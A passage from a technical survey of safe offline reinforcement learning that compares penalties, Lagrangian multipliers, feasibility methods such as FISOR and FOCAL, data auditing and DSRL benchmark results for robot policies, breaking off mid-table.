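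The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm does well under many reward functions at once. These functions agree on the data but differ elsewhere, and one of them subtracts a large amount for every step outside the data. Pessimism therefore works like a heavy penalty for leaving the data, and unlike a penalty for falling, it doesn't need a recorded example of the event it penalizes. The discounted probability that the policy has left the data shrinks towards zero as the amount of data and the degree of pessimism increase.

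This can make the policy safe only if the data covers no unsafe states and some safe policy can stay within the states it covers. The behaviour policy need not have been safe, because the designer can delete the unsafe transitions before training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not account for how hard it is to find such a policy by training.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with a separate cost signal for unsafe behaviour. A simple point robot or a car had to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or move in circles. They deleted every transition with a cost, kept the true reward and gave the algorithms no penalty or budget. They counted a policy as safe if its average total cost was at most 34.29. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 datasets and PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, on 6. The best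 specialised safe algorithm for each dataset, trained on the full data with cost labels, was safe on 7. On the circle tasks, the average total costs of ATAC and PSPI were 2.4 to 6 times the limit.

These results show that filtering can compete with specialised methods, but the standard was lenient. Neither algorithm achieved an average cost below about 17, so no policy was safe in every run. Li and colleagues also chose the best training settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recorded data cannot do. They call the results preliminary.

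### When the reward still matters

The effect depends on the algorithm. In a second walking task, CQL, a popular offline method that also lowers the values of unrecorded actions, needed the recorded falls. The table gives the average number of steps before the robot fell, out of a maximum of 1,000. The recorded runs averaged 840 steps.

| Training data | ATAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, falls included | 977 | 991 |
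| True reward, falls deleted | 990 | 130 |
| Zero reward, falls deleted | 1,000 | 105 |
| Random reward, falls deleted | 998 | 87 |
| Negated reward, falls deleted | 1,000 | 322 |

Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates became unstable without end-of-run markers. Whatever the cause, deleting unsafe transitions before training with CQL may make the policy less safe.

The more kinds of behaviour a dataset contains, the more the learner depends on the reward, including any penalty, to choose among them. One hopper dataset combined the behaviour of many policies, so there were many ways to stay within the data. With the wrong rewards, ATAC's policies still stayed upright for more than 900 steps, but their task scores dropped from 101.5 to between 48 and 77. In a task where no run ended early, wrong rewards in most cases gave results that were at best close to behaviour cloning.

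A designer with safe, fairly narrow data and a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm may therefore need no penalty. The same effect makes it hard to tell whether a heavy penalty caused a good result. If a penalised hopper stays upright for 1,000 steps, the penalty may not be the reason, because ATAC achieved the same on one dataset with a reward that punished staying upright.

Pessimism can also work against the designer. If nearly all recorded trips took the short route, a pessimistic learner will estimate a low value for the long one. Adding a penalty relabels the rewards, and Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels cannot easily correct a bias in the data.

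### Records that stop before the accident

The states before an accident remain dangerous even if the accident is deleted from the data. If an operator stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the recording ends in a state that breaks no rule, even though the robot would have hit the wall without help. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* calls such states safe but infeasible. The car that is too close to the pedestrian to stop is also in such a state, but the robot's recording contains no collision, so the learner can't find out from it that the last state leads to one.

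PROCO, the method proposed there, adds the missing information from outside the data. It gives a large language model a written description of what counts as unsafe and has it write a short program that labels states by a somewhat stricter standard. The program should flag all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe data. If it misses either target, the language model revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. In one task, the first version flagged states within 0.3 metres of a hazard and had a similar rule for pillars. Together, the two rules flagged 2 per cent of the safe samples. The next version used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent, and the final one used 0.45 metres.

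PROCO also trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the recorded transitions. It starts from recorded states, simulates the policy's actions with random noise, labels the predicted states and keeps the simulated runs that contain a violation. These artificial unsafe samples train only the estimate of danger, while the reward estimate and the policy still learn from the recorded data.

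The tests of PROCO covered 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 in walking or swimming under a speed limit. All unsafe data was removed except the 100 samples used to check the labelling program. Although the stated aim is zero cost, a policy counted as safe if its average total cost was at most 10. FISOR, an existing safe offline algorithm, produced no safe policies by itself, and its average cost was 107. With PROCO, it produced safe policies on 15 tasks, and its average cost fell to 6. PROCO also raised the number of tasks with a safe policy from 2 to 8 for LSPC and from 1 to 12 for CAPS.

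The safer policies earned much less reward. FISOR's average fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset, and it was around zero in the two car tasks with buttons. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from robots that hardly attempt the task.

The developers also tested the method with parts removed. Relabelling the recorded data without artificial samples gave an average cost of 12.7, and using artificial samples without relabelling gave 10.1. Both costs are far below 107, and both versions use the labelling program, so much of the improvement seems to come from the written description of danger, which the data did not contain.

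The artificial samples are only as good as the learned model. PROCO normally predicts one step ahead, which gave the average cost of 6 reported above. Predicting two steps ahead raised the average cost to 8.7, and predicting five steps ahead raised it to 44. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the environment is harder to predict. In the speed-limit tasks, the average cost stayed below 5 even with five-step predictions. The cautious labels help because they place the boundary of the unsafe region closer to the recorded states, so the model does not have to predict as far.

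PROCO was still needed when the dataset included a few recorded accidents. With a tenth of the original unsafe data restored, FISOR had an average cost of 67 to 71 alone and 7 to 8 with PROCO, across three random selections of that data. The choice between using FISOR alone and adding PROCO became a trade-off between reward and safety only when all the unsafe data was restored.

Li and colleagues used a higher cost limit than the PROCO tests, so these results do not necessarily contradict their success with filtered data. On the easier goal task for the point robot, ATAC's average cost of about 32 counted as safe in their test, while behaviour cloning's cost of 33 counted as unsafe in the PROCO tests. None of Li and colleagues' filtered results would have met PROCO's limit of 10. The comparison is rough because the two groups prepared their data separately and the PROCO tests did not include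 ATAC or PSPI.

### Auditing a dataset

A designer can find most of these problems before training. The first step is to divide the data into regions that matter for the hazard, for example by speed, distance to the nearest obstacle, weather and the action taken, and to count the visits and unsafe events in each. The counts should be of separate runs rather than time steps, because a robot that lies on the floor for fifty steps has fallen only once. In regions with several recorded events, the policy can learn from the penalty. If a region has no events in thousands of visits, the risk there is probably low, but if it has only two visits, the risk is unknown. Some runtime shields use intervals that can be computed from the same counts.

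If a region has no unsafe events, the designer can next look for near misses by applying stricter versions of the definition, as PROCO does when it moves the boundary from 0.3 to 0.45 metres, and counting how many recorded states each version flags. The designer can also count emergency braking and human takeovers. Near misses can be penalized too, with the drawback already described for stumbles. If the region has no near misses either, the dataset cannot show where the danger begins, and the designer needs a simulator, new data or a rule from someone who understands the hazard.

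The labels need checking for false falls as well as missed ones. False falls on the long route, like those from the faulty sensor, can make the short route look better. At a penalty of 1,000, a single false fall among 200 trips lowers the long route's average from 8 to 3, below the 4.95 average of a short route with one real fall on record.

Missed events can be harder to notice. In one of PROCO's speed-limit tasks, the recorded speed was taken at the end of each time step and could differ from the speed during the step. A labelling program with a 5 per cent safety margin therefore missed 2 of the 100 known violations, and one with a 10 per cent margin still missed 1. The final program used a 15 per cent margin.

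Some datasets have no labels for individual steps. *SafeMIL* (2025) notes that such labels can be difficult to obtain and that it is easier to mark a whole trajectory as undesirable. Its method learns from a small number of trajectories marked this way and many unlabelled ones. A trajectory label does not identify which transition should receive an ordinary penalty, and applying the penalty to the last one may punish a harmless action long after the mistake.

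The designer should also find out why each recording ended. An accident, a time limit and a human intervention can all look the same in the file, but training needs to handle them differently. If the software treats an intervention as an ordinary ending with a value of zero, a robot that loses reward at every step may learn to seek interventions. If it treats the intervention as a time limit, the learner estimates the value of the last state as if the robot could have continued safely. Marking interventions separately lets the designer penalise them as near misses or exclude them.

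Episode endings also complicate deleting unsafe events. Li and colleagues removed the whole transition in which the robot fell because its ending marker in effect adds a fallen state where the robot can remain forever. If that state stayed in the data, a learner could fall and still be within the data.

The last check is to retrain the policy with the penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged, using several random seeds for both versions. The designer compares how often each version causes unsafe events in a simulator or in supervised trials. If the rates are about the same, the penalty made little difference, and a larger one is unlikely to help when the dataset contains few unsafe events. If the rate is clearly higher without the penalty, the penalty was reducing unsafe events, and its effect depends on the recorded events and labels the audit examined. Training a third version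 without the unsafe transitions shows whether the algorithm also relies on the endings, as CQL did.

Li and colleagues go further and recommend training with wrong rewards as a way of measuring how much the data alone contribute. Their score is

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\}},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies trained on wrong rewards. If the worst of these policies earns nothing, the score is 1, and it grows without limit as that policy approaches the best possible return. With 100 as the best return, ATAC's results give a score of about 12 for the hopper dataset with the 457-step runs. For a dataset of mixed quality from the task where no run ended early, the score is about 1.7. The formula measures task performance, so a designer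 concerned with safety should also count the unsafe events of each policy. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps would score badly here without ever falling.

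## Training the network with a penalty, a constraint or a feasibility test

Even if the dataset contains correctly labelled falls, training still has to propagate the penalty from each fall back to the decision that caused it. Suppose the robot drives onto a wet ramp, slides for three steps whatever it does, and falls off the end. The penalty is 100, the discount factor is 0.99 and there are no other rewards.

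### How one penalty spreads

Q-learning first lowers the value of the last sliding step to −100. The target is then 0.99 × −100 = −99 for the step before it, −98.01 for the first sliding step, and −97.03 for driving onto the ramp. As at the top of the staircase, the low values stop spreading back where the record includes a good alternative, such as a path round the ramp with a value of 5.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, many algorithms train a separate network, the actor, to choose actions, and use the average value of its choices instead of the maximum. If the actor drives onto the ramp one time in ten, the state before the ramp is worth 0.1 × −97.03 + 0.9 × 5, or about −5.2. Normally the actor would soon learn to avoid the ramp, and the value would return to 5. But an offline actor usually has to stay close to the recorded behaviour. If one recorded trip in ten used the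 ramp, the actor may keep using it, and the state before it stays undervalued.

A large penalty can also dominate the training of a neural network. The network's predictions share parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the squared difference between predictions and targets. Suppose 10,000 ordinary transitions have a typical error of 1, so their squared errors add up to about 10,000. A single fall that the network values at 0 adds another 10,000 if the penalty is 100, and a million if the penalty is 1,000, which is a hundred times the total for the ordinary transitions.

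### Values that are too low and values that are too high

A deliberately crude example shows what this can do to the other values. A robot chooses how far from a ledge to drive. The dataset contains eleven trips, one at each whole number of metres from 0 to 10. The robot fell at 0 metres and received $-P$, and every other trip earned 8. Instead of a neural network, the program fits a straight line by least squares:

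$$\hat Q(x) = 8 - (P+8)\,\frac{7-x}{22}.$$

| Distance from the ledge | Recorded reward | Fitted value, $P = 100$ | Fitted value, $P = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | $-P$ | −26.4 | −312.7 |
| 1 m | 8 | −21.5 | −266.9 |
| 5 m | 8 | −1.8 | −83.6 |
| 10 m | 8 | 22.7 | 145.5 |
| 12 m | none | 32.5 | 237.1 |

The line undervalues the safe trips near the ledge. Where a wall leaves only the first five metres free, every trip has a value below 0 once the penalty is above 80, so a robot that can stand still for a value of 0 will stop moving. Where there is more room, the robot will make a long detour.

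At 12 metres, the line overestimates the value. It gives this distance a value four times the best recorded reward, although nobody has driven there and there may be another ledge. The robot will choose this distance if it can. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increases the estimate further. The maximum also passes the error back to earlier states, and at a discount factor of 0.99, about 90 per cent of it remains ten steps earlier.

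A neural network can fit curves that a line cannot, so its errors are usually smaller and closer to the fall. More recorded trips near the ledge would also reduce the errors. But in this example every error is proportional to $P + 8$, so a penalty far above the threshold makes the errors larger, even though it does no harm to the exact optimal policy. Dividing all rewards by 100 makes the numbers easier for the training software to handle but leaves their proportions unchanged.

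### A multiplier that adjusts the penalty

Lagrangian methods let training set the size of the penalty. The designer supplies a cost budget $\kappa$, and the method trains the policy to maximise

$$V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \kappa),$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of one unit of cost. A common rule updates it after each round of training:

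$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - \kappa)\}.$$

Here $\hat C$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty weight rises while $\hat C$ is above the budget and falls while $\hat C$ is below it.

In the route example, suppose the owner accepts 0.005 falls per trip and the step size is 1,000. The multiplier starts at 0, so the robot takes the short route. That route leads to 0.01 falls per trip, twice the accepted rate, so the multiplier rises by 5 in each round. When the multiplier passes 190, the robot switches to the long route, the rate drops to 0 and the multiplier starts to decrease. From then on the policy alternates between the two routes.

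The robot falls an average of about 0.005 times per trip over many rounds, the rate the owner asked for. But the designer normally deploys the network from the last round, which always takes just one of the two routes.

Like a fixed penalty, the multiplier depends on what the record contains. With 200 recorded trips by the short route, the estimated cost exceeds 0.005 only if the record contains at least two falls. The chance that it contains fewer is 40.5 per cent, and the multiplier then stays at 0 and the robot always takes the short route. In the same datasets, a fixed penalty of 1,000 led to the short route with a probability of only 13.4 per cent, so the multiplier is more likely to result in the wrong route here than a heavy penalty. With 1,200 recorded trips, the chance that the multiplier stays at 0 drops below 5 per cent.

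Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, that training can become unstable. The reward estimate, the cost estimate and the policy depend on one another, and the multiplier adds a further layer of optimisation, so small errors in one part can spread to the others.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DRCORL, a method for handling the conflict between reward and cost. DRCORL first trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible action over several steps, to imitate the recorded behaviour. It then trains a simpler, faster network to stay close to that imitation. When raising reward and lowering cost require conflicting changes to this network, DRCORL removes from each change the part that opposes the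 other and averages what remains.

They also prove a limit on the cost of the new policy $\pi$:

$$V_c^{\pi} \le V_c^{\pi_b} + \frac{(c_{\max} + \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{adv}})\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ limits how far the new policy differs from the behaviour policy, and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}}$ measures how costly the recorded actions are under the new policy. The bound starts from the cost of the recorded behaviour, so it doesn't help if the recorded driver was already over the budget.

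The bound is also very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99, with $c_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{adv}} = 0$, the last term is $10{,}000\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{dist}}}$. Total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless $\epsilon_{\text{dist}}$ is below 0.00005. In a separate result for small environments, Guo and colleagues divide the amount by which cost could exceed the budget into two parts. More training rounds shrink one part but not the other, which comes from evaluating the policy on a limited dataset.

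Measuring how much the size of a penalty matters in real networks would require training the same algorithm on the same data with several penalties. Chemingui and colleagues come close to this with O3SRL, a method that uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to repeatedly choose a multiplier from a small set of values between 0 and 5. They tested sets of 2, 5 and 10 values, which changed the spacing between multipliers but not the range. In the route example, no multiplier up to 5 would be enough, because the threshold is 190. A designer who uses such a range has to check that it suits the scale of the rewards.

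### Treating unrecorded actions as costly

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) explain in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* why combining a cost budget with a rule that keeps the policy close to the data can fail. Suppose half of the recorded trips took the short route and the owner accepts at most 0.001 falls per trip. A policy that has to match the recorded proportions takes the short route half the time and falls 0.005 times per trip, so no multiplier can satisfy both requirements.

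Deleting the unsafe trips removes the conflict but also removes the high rewards some of them earned. The best policy may need to combine a fast stretch from an unsafe trip with a careful stretch from a safe one. Xu and colleagues also tested BEAR-Lagrangian, which has one multiplier for the cost and another for closeness to the data. The two multipliers rose alternately until the reward had little influence on the policy.

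Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) drops the rule that the policy must match the data and instead treats unrecorded actions as unsafe. It first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Actions with unusual codes count as unrecorded. Training then raises the estimated cost of these actions to about one and a half times the limit.

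The reward estimate uses the target

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa)\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated reward and cost of an action. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an action that is too costly or unrecorded contributes nothing to the value of the previous state. The policy then maximises the reward estimate with the same indicator applied.

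Zero is a cautious value only if rewards cannot be negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. If the robot loses 1 per step, a safe route may be worth −50 and a forbidden action 0, so the policy would prefer the forbidden action. A designer whose step rewards are negative has to add a constant to them before using CPQ.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots, with a limit on joint torque, which wears out the motors. Half of the data came from a policy that exceeded the limit. CPQ earned more reward than the simple combinations while staying within the limit. Its torque was sometimes well below the limit because the method had misclassified recorded actions as unrecorded.

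CPQ is designed for budget safety. It protects against the overvalued trip at 12 metres because it can treat that action as costly even if no accident was recorded there. In this respect it resembles the pessimism behind the survival instinct. For recorded actions, however, it has the same problem as a fixed penalty. If the 200 recorded trips by the short route contain no fall, the estimated cost of that route is 0 and CPQ permits it. Xu and colleagues prove that their policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit, but the true cost can still exceed it.

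### Learning where safety is still possible

Zheng and colleagues want to avoid every violation, so they cannot use a budget above zero. But a budget of zero does not work well, because costs are never negative and a network would have to estimate a value of exactly zero for every safe state. Small errors would make nearly all states look unsafe.

Their method, FISOR, measures the worst moment of the future instead of the total cost. Each state gets a number $h(s)$ that is negative if the state is permitted and positive if it is a violation. The danger of a state is

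$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

the worst value of $h$ on the way ahead if the policy does its best to avoid danger. States with a danger of zero or less make up the feasible region, which is the viable set under another name. To learn this quantity from data, the method uses the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}.$$

In FISOR, a violation raises the estimated danger of the states before it but does not change the reward. In feasible states, FISOR trains the policy to maximize reward among actions whose estimated danger is at most zero. In infeasible states, it trains the policy to minimize the violation, regardless of reward. FISOR learns the feasible region before the policy, so errors in the policy cannot affect the learned region.

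The designer still has to choose the value of $h$ for violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* follows FISOR in setting $h$ to −1 for permitted states and to $M = 25$ for violations. With these values and a discount factor of 0.99, a state $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation has a danger of $26 \times 0.99^k - 1$. This is negative once $k$ reaches about 325, so the method would wrongly treat states that far back as feasible. A larger $M$ extends the range, just as a larger penalty does, but $M$ doesn't have to outweigh any reward.

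Random accidents create a larger problem. Training averages over the recorded outcomes of an action, so the danger of the short route is roughly 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.74. Because this value is negative, the route counts as feasible even though the robot falls on one trip in a hundred. With $M = 25$, any one-step risk below about 3.8 per cent passes the test, and $M$ would have to exceed 99 to rule out the short route. FISOR is meant to keep every run safe, but in a random environment its test limits risk to a level that depends on $M$.

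Raising $M$ can also make the policy too cautious. The danger of a state should be that of its least dangerous action, but unrecorded actions can look safer than they are. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum over recorded actions only, with a loss that penalises estimates above an action's danger more heavily than estimates below it. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state have a danger of 25 and the other half −1. If overestimates get nine times the weight of underestimates, the estimate is 1.6, and the method treats the state as infeasible although half of the recorded actions were safe. With $M = 99$, the estimate rises to 9. The policy then gives up reward that it could have earned safely, much as the robot near the ledge did.

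FISOR also needs violations in its training data. Without any, $h$ is −1 throughout the data, so the whole dataset looks feasible. This would explain why FISOR failed in the PROCO tests when it had only safe data.

### Turning the estimates into a policy

FISOR trains its policy by weighted behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those estimated to be better. A common weight is $\exp(\hat A/\tau)$, where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage of an action over the average for its state and $\tau$ is a temperature setting. The exponential magnifies errors, so overestimating an advantage by $3\tau$ gives the action about 20 times the weight it should have. Most software caps the weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight, even if their estimated advantages differ.

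*Certified Safety Curation* reports that weighting can fail even without estimation errors. It tested this on nine tasks by weighting the recorded actions with exact safety values, calculated from the true costs. On two tasks with a budget of 20, the resulting policies had costs of 235 and 169. The paper argues that avoiding an accident takes a whole sequence of actions, such as braking and then turning, and that weighting individual actions breaks up the sequence.

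On the five tasks with a speed limit, a learned safety value did better than at least one of the exact ones. The exact cost stayed at zero until the robot broke the limit, whereas the network's values worsened as the robot approached it. The spreading that caused problems at the ledge gave a useful early warning here. A moderate amount of spreading can help, although a heavy penalty may produce too much.

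*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses weighting to build a restricted set of actions. Its method, LSPC, trains an autoencoder like CPQ's but gives low-cost actions more weight, so the most typical codes stand for the safer recorded actions. Another network then searches a narrow range around the centre for the code with the highest reward. The designer controls how cautious the policy is by setting the width of that range. LSPC is trained to keep cost low, without using the budget. Its cost estimate comes from the recorded costs, so it also cannot account for accidents missing from the record.

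FOCAL, the method from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's feasibility test but avoids exponential weights. It moves recorded actions in the feasible region slightly in the direction that raises the estimated reward, and those in the infeasible region in the direction that lowers the estimated danger. It leaves out recorded actions that look unsafe in a feasible state.

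After training, FOCAL generates several candidate actions in each state, 16 in one set of experiments. It discards those with an estimated danger above zero and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the least dangerous candidate. Near the edge of the feasible region, it draws the candidates from a narrower range. According to the paper, this filter reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because both the danger estimates and the number of candidates are limited. FOCAL needed 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, while FISOR, which uses a diffusion model, needed about 18.

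### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Most comparisons of these methods use DSRL, a benchmark introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Its 38 tasks come from Safety Gymnasium (21), Bullet Safety Gym (8) and the driving simulator MetaDrive (9). Bullet Safety Gym has shorter runs and more kinds of robot than Safety Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits, recorded their behaviour and thinned out near-duplicates, which left more than 75,000 trajectories.

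The datasets therefore contain behaviour ranging from cautious to reckless, and plenty of it is unsafe. A careful driver's record would be very different, so good results on DSRL are weak evidence that a method will work on accident-free data.

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. The 26-task results come from the 2026 paper on FOCAL, with a limit of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks. The 15-task results come from the 2026 paper *Certified Safety Curation*, with limits of 20 and 25. The 28-task results come from Koirala and colleagues (2024) and are averages over three limits. For the 26-task test, the table also shows how many of the successes had a reward of at least 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 1 is the best.

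| Method | Within limit, 26 tasks | Within limit and reward at least 0.1, 26 tasks | Within limit, 15 tasks | Within limit, 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, all data | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Behaviour cloning, safe trajectories | – | – | 12 | 24 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| CDT | 10 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| LSPC | 15 | 15 | – | 28 |
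| FISOR | 26 | 22 | – | 28 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 24 | – | – |

BCQ-Lag, which combines an offline method with a learned multiplier, is the method in this table most similar to a heavy penalty. It met the limit on only one of 26 tasks, and its average cost was higher than plain behaviour cloning's in all three groups of tasks. The multiplier may have been adjusted using cost estimates that were too low, or training may have been unstable, but the results don't show which. They also don't show whether a fixed penalty would have done better or worse.

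CPQ's 12 successes are not much use, because its reward on every one was zero or below, no better than the worst recorded run. Koirala and colleagues call its behaviour on one driving task "trivially safe". FISOR and FOCAL also earned almost no reward on the two tasks in which a car has to press buttons.

CDT is a network that takes a target reward and a target cost and generates behaviour meant to match both. In the *Certified Safety Curation* tests, lowering the target cost had little effect. Even with a target of one fifth of the budget, CDT exceeded the budget on eight navigation tasks. After retraining on a selection of mostly safe trajectories, it stayed within the budget in all 36 runs on four tasks, including two of those eight.

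The columns differ partly because their limits differ. LSPC met the limit on all 28 tasks in its developers' own tests but on only 15 of 26 under the stricter limits. The choice of tasks also matters, because the 26-task test leaves out every task with the point robot. On two of those, *Certified Safety Curation* found that even a policy trained only on safe trajectories exceeded the budget of 25, with costs of 32.9 and 44.2.

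A mean cost below the limit can also hide training runs that exceeded it, and a designer who deploys one trained network may deploy one of those. On one navigation task, FOCAL's three training runs had a mean cost of 0.65 times the limit and a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one of the three runs must have been at nearly twice the limit. On a walking task, FISOR had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so at least one run was about 30 per cent over.

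*DexDICE* (2026) describes an imitation method that learns from ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones, and the rest of the dataset without reward or cost labels. The method met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Its datasets differ from the standard ones, so this result can't be ranked with the others, but it suggests that a few well-chosen examples can replace much of the labelling.

### Choosing a method

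A fixed penalty suits a designer who wants as few unsafe events as possible and whose dataset contains many such events, along with examples of how to avoid them. It is the easiest method to add to existing software, and training with several penalty sizes shows whether the size matters for the task. If the policy slows down or stops moving as the penalty grows, the network is probably applying the penalty to safe situations too, and labelling an earlier warning sign may work better than increasing the penalty further.

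A multiplier suits motor wear because the harm is small, frequent and easy to count, and the owner can say how much is acceptable. For rare and serious accidents, estimates of the harm are too uncertain to use for adjusting the multiplier. Even for motor wear, BCQ-Lag's poor results are a reason to try behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories first. The cloning method needs enough safe examples and retraining for each new limit, but it did better on DSRL than several more complicated methods.

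Feasibility methods have the best record when each violation is serious and the environment is fairly predictable, provided that the dataset includes violations and the states leading up to them. The designer should compare $M$ with the smallest risk that matters. A risk of one in a thousand requires an $M$ of about 1,000 instead of 25, and the larger $M$ will increase errors near the edge of the feasible region. The published results do not show that violations never occur, since a policy could pass with an average of five or ten units of cost per run.

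If the recorded data contain no accidents, neither a multiplier nor a feasibility test will provide information about them. A pessimistic method can still keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which helps if that behaviour was safe.

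## Testing whether the penalised policy is safe

The designer has to find out how often a policy causes unsafe events, whatever method produced it. In the most direct test of heavy penalties, Brorholt and colleagues trained agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 and counted the violations without a shield in place.

### Five simulated systems and four penalties

The random walk is the simplest of the five systems. An agent has to cross a finishing line before time runs out, and each step can be fast and expensive or slow and cheap. In the bouncing ball, the agent has to keep a ball moving with as few hits as possible. In the third system, a car has to follow another as closely as it can without crashing. The last two systems come from industry. A voltage converter has to hold its output within half a volt of 15 volts while switching as little as possible. An oil pump has to keep the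 volume in a tank between two limits, and preferably low, while consumption varies.

Brorholt and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each setting and evaluated every agent in 1,000 runs. Agents trained with low penalties had the lowest running costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it, and one bouncing-ball strategy trained with a penalty of 1,000 was still unsafe.

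That strategy hits the ball about 48 times in 120 seconds, and each hit adds 1 to the total the agent is trained to minimise. With no penalty, the total is lowest if the agent never hits the ball. With a penalty of 10, letting the ball come to rest still gives a lower total than 48 hits. A penalty of 100 or 1,000 makes abandoning the ball worse than hitting it, but taking a small risk might still lower the average total. With a penalty of 1,000, avoiding one hit lowers the average total if the added risk of the ball coming to rest is less than 1 in 1,000. The ball loses a random 3 to 15 per cent of its speed at each bounce, so such small risks may well exist. The penalised strategy could therefore have been unsafe because even 1,000 was too low, or because training did not find the best strategy. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

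All five experiments used a train-then-deploy setup rather than a fixed dataset. The trade-off between running cost and safety should also appear with recorded data because it comes from the objective. The violation rates won't transfer, since offline they also depend on the dataset's coverage and on how closely the algorithm keeps to the recorded behaviour. An offline policy could even be safer if that behaviour was careful.

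### Later results from simulators

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents with and without a shield in extended versions of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. On a slippery cliff, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into lava. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training. In another world, the agent also lost 0.01 per step and had to avoid a patrolling adversary. The unshielded agents' reward stayed low in that world, and the adversary kept catching them.

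These results are weak evidence against heavy penalties because Pranger and Könighofer counted violations during training, when agents still try random actions, and because their penalty, a loss of 1, was light. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a ten-step detour lowers the value of the goal from 1 to about 0.90. A direct path that ends in lava on 4 per cent of trips is worth about 0.92, so the optimal policy would take the direct path.

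Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tried heavier penalties on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target past two pillars. The arm has no sensor for the pillars, so it cannot detect a change in their thickness, but it can learn from experience roughly where they are because they drift only slightly around fixed positions. It can pass through a pillar, and is penalised for every time step its tip spends inside. Hao trained the arm with pillars of 3 cm radius and tested it with pillars of up to 5.5 cm. The table shows how often it reached the target without touching a pillar.

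| Training reward | Trained policies | Clearance at 3 cm | Safe success, 3 cm | Safe success, 4 cm | Safe success, 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and a charge for closeness | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

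Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 10 reduced collisions with pillars of the training size from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. It helped much less with thicker pillars, because a penalty for touching a 3 cm pillar gives the arm little reason to stay well clear of it. Training for the policies in the last row also penalised coming within 8 cm of a pillar or rising above it. This penalises a warning sign rather than the collision itself, and it made the arm's path about 19 per cent longer. Hao doesn't rule out that a collision penalty above 10 would keep the arm farther from the pillars.

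### Penalty sweeps on recorded data

Chemingui and colleagues tested five weights on cost with a fixed dataset, as a side experiment to O3SRL. They held the weight constant throughout each training run. The task was to fly a simulated drone in a circle without leaving a permitted area.

| Fixed weight on cost | Reward | Average cost as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 | 18.18 |
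| Second | 0.86 | 16.52 |
| Third | 0.55 | 2.47 |
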